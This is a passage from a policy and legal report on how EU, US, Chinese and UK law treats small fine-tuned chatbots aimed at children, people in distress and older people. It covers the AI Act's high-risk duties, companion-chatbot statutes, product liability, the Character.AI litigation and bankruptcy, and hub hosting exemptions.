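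| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | State how accurate the system is and keep it consistent | Partly |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Keep written procedures for design, testing, changes and complaints | Hardly |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Pass a notified body's check for devices, or an internal check for most Annex III uses | Internal check only |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Collect experience from use and report deaths and serious harm | Not for offline copies |

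The testing duty is the most valuable and among the easiest to meet. The student could write two hundred messages a child might send, decide how many bad answers are too many before running the test, and publish the result. Choosing a threshold that an authority would accept is harder because there is no agreed one.

Data governance is much harder for a fine-tuner, who usually has no way to examine the base model's training data. The fine-tuning data may also be a poor match for the model's users. For example, a start-up would struggle to show that the sessions with hospice carers used in MentalChat16K represent anxious teenage boys.

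Some of the Act's duties are written for organisations. A hobbyist has no complaints procedure and no colleagues to supervise the system, and can't monitor a model that runs on other people's computers. The Act reduces some of the paperwork for small companies but doesn't waive the duties. A start-up with two employees could probably meet them if it ran the model on its own server, where it could keep logs and correct mistakes, but it would have to give up the offline version and the privacy that comes with it.

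Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and small firms face the lower of the two caps. I expect few lone uploaders to try to comply. Those who know about the rules will reword the model card or block downloads, and the rest will change nothing.

### Will medical devices leave the Act's direct regime?

Products in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, which has included medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk duties as well as those in their own laws. Article 2(2) exempts products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, from nearly all of the Act. The high-risk duties apply to them only when the EU writes those duties into the products' own laws.

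The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device regulation would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B. If Parliament and the member states agree, the chatbot on Card B could still be classed as high-risk, but the duties in the table would no longer apply to it directly. Its notified body would check it against device law, including any AI requirements added to that law later.

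The case for the move is that device makers already have risk management, technical files and incident reporting, and don't need two versions of each. But device law has no detailed equivalent of Article 10's rules on training data. Until the EU added one, a conventional device check could miss a weakness of counselling models that Article 10 addresses. The reform could have a larger effect if it also lowered some software to class I, because that software would need no notified body and would no longer be high-risk.

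The 2026 amendment made a smaller change of the same kind. Its new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already give equal or better protection, and allows it to limit the overlapping AI Act duties there. Because these limits must not lower the overall level of protection, they should remove paperwork but keep the training-data rules.

### Exploiting people's vulnerabilities

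Some rules apply whatever a system's class. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, one of which is exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Under Article 5(1)(b), a system is illegal if it meets three conditions:

1. It exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour.
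3. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Children are covered because of their age, and people with dementia should be covered because of a disability. The ban can apply even if the maker didn't intend to distort users' behaviour, because the effect is enough. In its 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the Commission gives the examples of a toy that encourages children to take on increasingly risky challenges and a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

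The ban doesn't cover ordinary bad answers. If Card A's storyteller mishandles a child's remark about being hit, or Card C's companion confirms a second tablet, that is a serious mistake but not exploitation. A companion comes closer to breaching the ban if its training rewards long conversations and it starts persuading a lonely man not to go out. An authority would need to see those conversations to prove a case, and if the model runs offline, they exist only in the man's home.

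### Telling people that it is a machine

Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

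For an adult typing into a Space, one line above the text box saying that the system is an AI is enough. That may not work for a talking toy bear, because a six-year-old may hear the line and still believe the bear is alive. Recital 132 asks providers to take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them, so a provider whose model card advertises to children or people with dementia must meet a higher standard.

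The Act requires users to be told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, but someone with dementia may have forgotten this by the next conversation. A good companion would repeat the notice, or answer honestly whenever the person asked who was speaking, but the article's wording does not clearly require either.

Article 50(2) also requires providers of systems that generate text, sound or pictures to mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect, as far as that is technically feasible. This applies to a generated bedtime story, though the marking won't protect the child who hears it. The student has probably never heard of this requirement.

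### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for products.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including exploiting vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people about a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on "nudify" systems, and marking of output from generators released before August 2026 |
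| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products such as medical devices and toys |

The EU gave missing standards and slow preparations in the member states as its reasons for the delay. A provider who follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the duty it covers. The Commission ordered the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

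The delay also has a lasting effect, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. A counselling app could therefore stay outside the duties for years if its maker avoided such changes, which gives the maker a reason not to make major corrections.

### The three cards, and what stays outside

The table applies all this to the fictional cards, assuming that each has a provider and forms part of a system.

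| Card | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A, as written, in a Space | No | A story at home is neither a regulated product nor an Annex III use |
| A's model in a talking bear | Possibly, from August 2028 | The toy maker must ask whether a bad answer could endanger a child |
| B, as written | Probably, from August 2028 | A notified body would have to check a class IIa device |
| B, changed to "stress" | Probably not | Wellness software that reads only typed text |
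| C, as written | Probably not | Chatting and reading out tablet times are not on any list |
| C, judging sadness from the voice | Yes, from December 2027 | Emotion recognition from biometric data |

Most of what hobbyists make for these groups falls outside the Act's high-risk class, including storytellers, homework helpers, wellness chatbots, text-based companions and simple reminders. General assistants are outside it too, unless their makers promote a high-risk use. All six kinds of system must still disclose that they are machines, and none may exploit its users.

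Annex III mostly covers systems that help someone in power, such as an examiner, employer or benefits office, make a decision about a person. That scope suits the scoring systems lawmakers had in mind and spares thousands of harmless programs from the duties, but an AI companion can harm someone without deciding anything about them. Having vulnerable users doesn't make a system high-risk either. Article 9(9) requires providers to consider children and other vulnerable groups, but only if their system is already high-risk.

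The Commission can't easily close this gap itself. Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III without a new law, and one of the criteria is whether the people at risk are vulnerable because of their age or circumstances. But a new use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas. A companion for people with dementia doesn't clearly belong in any of them, so adding it would probably take another amendment by Parliament and the member states.

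## Which laws on chatbots protect children, people in distress and older people?

A wellness chatbot that reads only typed text can stay outside both medical device law and the AI Act's high-risk class. Since 2025, several US states and China have adopted laws that cover chatbots because of what they do, such as keeping someone company, or who uses them, whether or not they make a medical claim. Nearly all these laws bind whoever offers the chatbot to the public, so they are weakest when a family downloads a model and runs it at home.

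### California's rules for companions

California's SB 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The definition sets no minimum size for operators and, unlike the EU rules on devices, doesn't depend on whether the activity is commercial, so a student or hobbyist could be an operator.

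Operators must do four things:

- Tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.
- Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.
- Warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- Remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, prompt them to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

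Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which products the law covers. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) interpret the law as covering only chatbots that can recall a user's past interactions, whether or not their makers designed them for companionship. The law would probably not cover Card A's Space if it forgets each story when the page closes. If the student added memory so the same hero could return the next night, the Space might count as a companion. The student would then have to warn visitors that it may not suit some minors, while the card still read "Safe for ages 6 and up".

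SB 243's crisis protocol protects adults as well as children. It requires a referral when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, so it could miss the indirect questions that models in the crisis study handled badly. The law doesn't require operators to test whether their protocol catches such questions.

### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California passed a much stricter law for children, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. According to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the law's sponsors, he died after "coaching by ChatGPT".

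The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires operators to either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. For chatbots in a browser, such as a Space, Eichen and Leong expect the state's forthcoming social media regulations to set the standard. The draft regulations accept facial age estimation but reject self-declaration, so a box marked "I am over 18" would not be enough.

Most of the other duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that admit children. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires them to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to describe their tests. By default, children get no more than an hour per session and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings.

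Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult, or claiming to have emotions. A talking bear that sustains a relationship with its owner would be a companion chatbot, so its maker would have to take reasonable measures to stop it from telling a six-year-old that it feels sad when she leaves.

The rule on treatment matters most for Card B. A chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless it was designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The FDA has authorised no generative chatbot for mental health, so the start-up would find it very hard to offer its "CBT companion" to Californian teenagers lawfully.

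Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 200 children could cost an operator $1 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue. Operators must have independent audits, but until 2032 this applies only to those with gross revenue of at least $500 million a year. The start-up would be exempt from the audit but would still have to do the risk assessment.

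The changeover seems to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's specific protections for known minors, and nothing in the text delays that deletion beyond 1 January, but the replacements don't start until July. During the gap, neither law would require an operator to remind a child to take a break.

### Other US rules for children

New York's governor signed a law in October 2026 that bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Providers must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't require a government identity document.

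Colorado's 2026 law goes further in that it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. A storytelling Space could therefore be covered even if it is not a companion chatbot.

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, requires some commercial online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect a child's personal information, including voice recordings. It applies to services that are aimed at children under 13 or know that they have such users. It doesn't govern what a chatbot tells a child. The FTC, which enforces the Act, updated its rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A service now generally needs separate parental consent before it gives a child's data to another company to train AI. The penalty for a single violation can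 exceed $50,000.

Under COPPA, a company would need a parent's consent if its toy bear sent a child's questions to the company's server. The student probably wouldn't need consent for the free Space, because it isn't commercial. A parent who consents still isn't told how the bear will respond to a question about self-harm.

### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois regulates the service a chatbot offers, whatever the user's age. Under its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, no individual or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada and Utah also adopted laws on AI and mental health in 2025. Nevada's law restricts AI that providers present as able to give professional care, while Utah's relies more on disclosure.

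Illinois defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, which covers more than device law does. Changing Card B's headline from "anxiety and depression" to "stress" would probably satisfy FDA, but it might not be enough in Illinois. The Act exempts self-help materials only if they don't purport to offer therapy, so the start-up would be wise to also drop "CBT", which stands for cognitive behavioural therapy.

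It is less clear whether the Act covers the free weights. The start-up could argue that a file is not a service, but its model card may still advertise a service. The Act would be much easier to enforce against the phone app.

The Act also bars licensed therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". That seems to rule out small classifiers that sort messages by signs of depression, even though a therapist could catch their mistakes. Anyone in Illinois can still download a counselling model and use it on their own.

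### China names older people

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship. They exclude education services and question-answering tools that don't involve such interaction, so Card A's storyteller may not be covered. Card C's companion would be covered if someone offered it to the public.

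The interim measures, translated in full into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), require providers to collect each user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, the provider must step in and promptly reach the guardian or emergency contact. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.

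Children get the strictest protection. Providers may not offer them virtual relatives or partners, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. For older users, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help.

The earlier draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) would have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives and required a human to take over the conversation when a user announced a suicide attempt. The final rules contain neither provision, and they encourage providers to expand into companionship for older people. A company may therefore sell an 85-year-old widow a voice that imitates her dead husband, although it may not sell a 15-year-old girl a voice that imitates her dead father.

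Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and app stores must check it. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), fines reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would worry a large company more than the fine.

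### What the UK leaves out

The UK's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. Under Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), guidance from the UK's online safety regulator, a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

1. Users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other.
2. It doesn't search several websites or databases to answer.
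3. It can't generate pornographic content.

A storyteller, a counselling app and a kitchen companion would normally meet all three. Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, a companion chatbot company with at least 100,000 monthly UK users, but only over age checks for pornography, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*.

A Space is a less clear case because one user makes it and others talk to it. In a 2024 letter, Ofcom suggested that the output of chatbots made by users counts as user-generated content, which the Act covers. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, doubts this because the Act's duties concern content that other users may encounter, and a private conversation with a bot would probably not qualify.

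The government has taken a power to close the gap and opened a consultation on 8 December 2026, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations should follow that year. Companies that break the rules could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the proposals concern illegal content, such as messages encouraging suicide, so they may not cover dangerous advice that might not be illegal, such as telling a confused man to take a second tablet.

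### When a family or care home runs the model

The table shows who would probably have duties under each law if a family downloaded Card A's storyteller to a laptop and a care home installed Card C's companion for its residents.

| Law | Card A on a family's laptop | Card C in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Probably no one | Possibly the care home |
| California, Adam's Law | Probably no one | Possibly the care home, which would mainly have to establish that users are adults |
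| Illinois | No one, since stories aren't therapy | No one, unless the home presents it as therapy |
| COPPA | No one, since no company collects data | No one, since the users are adults |
| China | No one | Doubtful |
| UK Online Safety Act | No one | No one |

California's law is the least clear about who counts as an operator. Under a literal reading, a mother who sets up a companion chatbot for her son makes it available to a user and would have to publish a suicide protocol on her website. A court would probably avoid that result by interpreting "platform" to mean something offered to the public. A care home is a more plausible operator because it provides the chatbot to paying residents.

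The home couldn't rely on SB 243's exemption for voice assistants, because the exemption doesn't cover devices whose output is likely to provoke an emotional response, and conversations about a resident's childhood or late wife would do that. It could better argue that the companion can't sustain a relationship because it has no record of the previous day's conversation. In China, the home could argue that this is internal use, which Latham & Watkins consider probably outside the rules, but residents are customers rather than staff.

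These laws are also hard to apply to the uploaders, because the family and the care home downloaded only the weights. In California, the operator might instead be the developer of a desktop chat program, who may never have heard of either model card, because the program lets people talk to the model.

Even a willing uploader couldn't meet most of these duties through the weights alone. Age checks, time limits and alerts to parents are part of the software around the model, and whoever downloads the model can leave them out. The uploader could train the model to suggest a crisis line, but further fine-tuning could make it do so less reliably.

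A good reason not to regulate the family itself is that enforcing a time limit or a crisis alert at home would mean monitoring conversations, and privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model there. Any duty would have to fall on someone earlier in the supply chain, such as the company that sells the device.

### Do older people have the least protection?

As written, these laws protect older people least. Children get age checks, parental controls, time limits and bans on particular behaviour. For people in distress, California requires a crisis protocol, Illinois bans unlicensed therapy and China imposes a duty to intervene. Of the laws described here, only China's has a provision specifically for older users, and the duties in that provision are general. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't cover ordinary mistakes.

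SB 243 requires an operator to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Someone with dementia may believe that a chatbot's voice is her sister's when a reasonable person would not, and in that case the rule requires no notice.

Older people benefit from protections that cover all adults. In California, for example, a suicidal 80-year-old is entitled to the same crisis referral as a suicidal 30-year-old. Copying the rules for children would be wrong, because most 80-year-olds don't need a relative's permission to use a chatbot.

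A law could avoid sorting people by age by basing a maker's duties on what it claims its product is for. Anyone who advertised a companion chatbot for people with dementia would then have to test how it answers repeated questions about medication, which none of these laws requires.

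## Who is liable when an uploaded model causes harm?

If a chatbot harms someone, the family can sue for compensation regardless of which safety rules applied beforehand. If the chatbot runs on a small open-weight model, the family first has to work out whom to sue.

Suppose a company downloads the free weights from Card B, the "CBT companion for anxiety and depression", and sells them inside its phone app for students. A 16-year-old in crisis asks the app a question that sounds factual but hints at a plan to harm herself. The app answers in detail, and she acts on the answer and ends up in hospital. The large developer of the base model, the start-up that fine-tuned and uploaded it, the app maker and the hub all had a part in this.

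### The app maker in the EU

In the EU, the app maker is the easiest of the four to sue because of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It covers personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a diagnosed worsening of depression could count, but an upsetting evening alone would not.

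A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product and the specific needs of its intended users. An app that promises help with depression therefore has to be safe for people with depression, some of whom will be suicidal. According to the preamble, a maker can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The line "Not a replacement for professional help" would do little to protect the app maker, and its terms of service can't exclude liability to the girl.

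She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when a chatbot may never repeat the answer. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the app maker to disclose evidence such as test results, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for example by skipping a medical-device check. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. An expert could put her question to the same model 200 times and count the dangerous answers, if someone had kept the exact version.

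The app maker might argue that the answer was information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who had followed a newspaper's wrong health tip, because a newspaper containing bad advice is not a defective product. But under the directive's preamble, manufacturers are responsible if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. An app that composes a new answer for one user fits that description better than a newspaper does.

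The girl's rights also depend on where she lives, since EU countries have to write the directive into national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new law covers apps and AI from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until parliament passes one, an Austrian court would probably apply the older law and interpret it in line with the directive where possible.

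Apps already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software. A substantial modification counts as a new release, so an app maker that retrains an old model for a riskier purpose brings it under the new rules.

### The start-up and the unpaid uploader

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market unless the upload is part of a business. The directive therefore almost certainly doesn't cover the student behind Card A or the hobbyist behind Card C. If a toy maker put the student's storyteller in a talking bear, the toy maker, not the student, would be liable for the storyteller's defects.

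The start-up has a weaker case. Its weights are free, but it uses them to advertise an app that it sells, and the directive can cover free products with a business purpose. If a court found that the directive covered the weights, it would treat the start-up as the manufacturer of a defective component. The girl could then claim the full amount from either company. The start-up could avoid paying by proving that the app maker's design caused the failure, for instance because the app maker had removed a filter for crisis messages.

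A small software maker can also agree with the company using its component that the company won't seek to recover the money from it. The start-up could try to put this in its licence, though a court would have to decide whether downloading a file counts as agreeing. A "no warranty" clause in the licence wouldn't bind the girl, who never saw it.

She would have to rely on national negligence laws to claim against an unpaid uploader. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI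 Act sets duties and fines and doesn't compensate injured people, so it wouldn't solve the girl's problem.

### The claim itself

Consumer law can apply to the advertising even if no one proves that the model is defective. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to claim falsely that a product can cure an illness. Under the directive, practices likely to affect mainly a vulnerable group are assessed by their effect on an average member of that group. A start-up advertising to people with depression would therefore have to consider how its headline reads to someone in a depressive episode. Authorities can also demand evidence for factual claims. In the US, the FTC can act against the same kind of claim, as it did with the melanoma apps.

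Both laws cover businesses, so a student's untested "Safe for ages 6 and up" probably breaks neither.

A chatbot can also make false claims during a conversation. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company behind it later put its users' chats up for sale. A fine-tuner who trains a model on counselling transcripts may teach it to make similar promises, because human counsellors make them.

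### The base developer

The developer of the base model could also be liable as a component manufacturer if it published the weights as part of its business. It would argue that the start-up caused the problem. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer, and turning a general model into a counsellor changes both its purpose and its risks.

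An expert could test this defence by asking both models the girl's question. If the base model refuses and the fine-tuned model answers, the defect probably arose in fine-tuning. If both answer, the base developer's defence is weaker, but it can still point out that it never claimed in its model card that the model could help with depression. Responsibility therefore tends to shift to whoever claims that a model is suitable for a particular use.

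### American claims against chatbot companies

US product liability law covers businesses that sell defective products, while negligence law covers anyone who fails to take reasonable care. Many states also allow claims against people who carelessly give false information that leads to physical injury, and such claims could apply to some model cards. In the best-known chatbot case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots.

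In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She allowed a claim against Google, which had worked closely with Character.AI, as the alleged maker of a component. A base developer that only published its model's weights would be further removed from the harm than Google.

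The girl's lawyers would therefore do better to attack the app's design than its answer. They could argue that the app had no reliable way to detect a crisis, or that nobody had told the model its users were teenagers. In the KIDBench tests, adding one sentence about the user's age considerably improved small models' answers, so leaving out such an easy precaution looks careless.

Companies can also blame the user. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI responded that he had misused ChatGPT. That defence would be much weaker for an app that advertises help with depression, because a user in despair would be using it as advertised.

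Character.AI agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, according to *Character.AI to Settle State Lawsuits Over Teen Suicide After $2.7B Google Agreement*. No jury decided whether its app was defective, so these cases are little help in predicting how a court would judge a small fine-tuned model.

### What the Character.AI bankruptcy means for claimants

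Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). High computing costs contributed to its problems, along with lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August. To save money, it had stopped developing its own base models and begun further training open-weight ones, as Card B's start-up does.

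A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against a company. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI proposes to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. The buyer would get the models and users but not the families' claims. The families would compete with other creditors for the company's remaining money, or claim on its insurance if it has any. Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, subject to better offers and the court's approval. That is less than the company's debts, and secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are usually paid first.

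The early court filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't address how the lawsuits will be treated. Still, if a company once valued at $1 billion can run out of money, a start-up with two employees could fail after one serious claim. A victim needs a defendant who can pay, which in this chain mostly means the base developer or the hub. Nvidia's $12.9 billion price for Hugging Face suggests that the hub could pay.

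### Can a notice reach a false claim?

In the EU, the hub would rely on the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The exemption is narrower in claims for damages. According to RPC's *The hosting defence*, a host facing such a claim can lose protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent, even without actual knowledge. The DSA also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

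The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, including in connection with a product. Card B's headline would be illegal content if the product is an uncertified medical device or if the claim misleads consumers. Card A's headline probably would not be, because the student is not a trader and a storyteller is not a medical device. A false and dangerous claim can therefore be legal, in which case only the hub's own policy can address it.

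A notice under Article 16 must give the exact link, explain why the content is illegal and, in most cases, name the sender. It gives the hub knowledge of the illegality only if a diligent host could recognise it without a detailed legal examination. A mother's notice saying "this therapy bot has never been tested" would probably fall short, because the hub would first have to work out whether the bot is a medical device. A notice with a regulator's decision attached would probably be enough, and one with a transcript of the model encouraging self-harm might be.

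Article 28 requires platforms open to minors, apart from the smallest companies, to take proportionate measures for minors' privacy, safety and security, whether or not anyone has sent a notice. A regulator could use it to ask why a hub recommends therapy Spaces to teenagers, though it is less clear that the girl could claim compensation under it. In June 2026 a German expert commission proposed a minimum age of 13 for AI companions, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*, but that would not have kept out a 16-year-old.

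### Promoting, running and charging for a model

The hosting exemption became less certain on 16 June 2026, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in two joined French cases, one about pornographic websites and the other about Coyote, a driving app that shares users' warnings of roadside checks. The court held that a provider controls information, and so loses the exemption, if its algorithm determines how, under what conditions and in what order of priority users see it (*Information society services*, 2026). Morrison Foerster explain that knowledge and control are separate tests, so a provider can lose the exemption without knowing about a particular item.

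The law firm De Bandt, in *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, distinguishes algorithms that only categorise or index content from those that go further and serve the provider's own interest. On that reading, a hub that lists counselling models under a tag is indexing. A list of "trending" models is closer to the second kind, because the hub's formula determines which models visitors see first.

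However, the ruling concerned an older directive, and the DSA's rules for recommendation systems seem to imply that platforms can use such systems and keep the exemption. Morrison Foerster therefore considers the ruling's effect on the DSA uncertain. Losing the exemption also doesn't by itself make a hub liable. The girl would still have to prove that the hub broke a law and that its ranking led the app maker to the model.

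Charging a fee probably affects a hub's liability exemption less than ranking models does. In a 2011 case about eBay, the court held that taking payment for a service doesn't end the exemption, but that promoting particular offers can. A newer ruling, C-421/24, deals with commercial partnerships between platforms and the people who post on them, according to the law firm Matheson. That ruling could matter for a hub that shares revenue with the makers of therapy bots.

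Running a model goes further than storing it. In a Space, the start-up supplies the program but the hub's computers produce the answer, so it is hard to describe the answer as something the start-up stored there. The hub could reply that it only rents out computing power, as a cloud company does.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a hub that puts its own name on a model is a manufacturer. Otherwise, it is most exposed if a court treats it as a distributor. An injured person can ask a distributor to name a responsible business in the EU or its own supplier, and the distributor is liable if it can't do so within a month. A hub that knows only an uploader's username would struggle to meet that request. But under the directive's preamble, platforms that merely connect buyers and sellers keep the Digital Services Act's liability exemption, and a hub of free files doesn't arrange sales.

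### Section 230 in the US

Hubs have stronger protection in the United States than in the EU. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. Unlike the EU exemption, this protection generally still applies after someone reports the content to the service. The start-up provided Card B's text, so the girl would have little chance of successfully suing the hub for leaving it online, even after her mother had complained.

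Section 230 doesn't cover information that a service helps to create, so it is a poor fit for the app maker, whose product writes the answers. Character.AI did not rely on it when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the Garcia case. A Space raises the same doubt about whether Section 230 protects the hub, and the hub's promotion of a model may too. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on the case of a ten-year-old who died after TikTok had shown her a dangerous challenge. It held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Other appeals courts have been more protective of platforms.

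### Should the hub pay?

The table shows how the EU result changes with the route by which the model reached the girl.

| Route | Who would probably be liable under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|
| Another company's app built on Card B | The app maker, and perhaps the start-up |
| The start-up's own app | The start-up |
| The start-up's free Space | The start-up, if the demo is part of its business |
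| A hobbyist's counselling model inside a company's app | The company |
| A hobbyist's counselling model on her own laptop | No one |

The case for hub liability is strongest in the last row of the table, and wherever the start-up is insolvent. Under the present rules, injured families bear the cost. The hub has money, a known address and the model card on its own site. If it had to pay for some of the harm, it would have a reason to check claims that nobody checks now.

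The main objection is that the hub would be liable for conduct it can't see. After the June ruling, the law firm Linklaters warned of claims against hosts over content "they cannot realistically be expected to moderate". A hub receiving about 3,100 models a day would probably delete everything that mentions children or depression, including research models, or demand identity documents and insurance. Large companies could meet those demands, but students and teams working in smaller languages might not. Smaller hubs might close, and uploaders could move to sites outside the reach of EU and US courts.

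That objection is convincing for files that a hub only stores, but much less so for models that it runs or recommends. A hub chooses which Spaces to feature, and it features few enough that its staff can read their cards. Making the hub liable for featured Spaces would add costs to its promotion business but not to ordinary uploads.

A girl harmed by a hobbyist's model on her laptop may have no one to claim compensation from. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets member states set up schemes to compensate people in that position, or whose defendant is insolvent, preferably without public money. A levy on the companies that profit from open models could fund such a scheme, although careful companies would also pay for the mistakes of others.

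## How could thousands of models be checked, and by whom?

Nobody has counted the model cards that make suitability claims, so any plan for checking them has to start from a guess. The calculation below uses the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads that Erfan and colleagues studied. The percentages and the reading time are assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
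| Models whose cards make a suitability claim | 1% of 97,940 | 979 |
| Real claims that a text filter finds | 90% of 979 | 881 |
| Other cards that the filter flags by mistake | 2% of 96,961 | 1,939 |
| Cards for a person to read | 881 + 1,939 | 2,820, of which 31% make a real claim |
| Reading time | 10 minutes a card | 470 hours |

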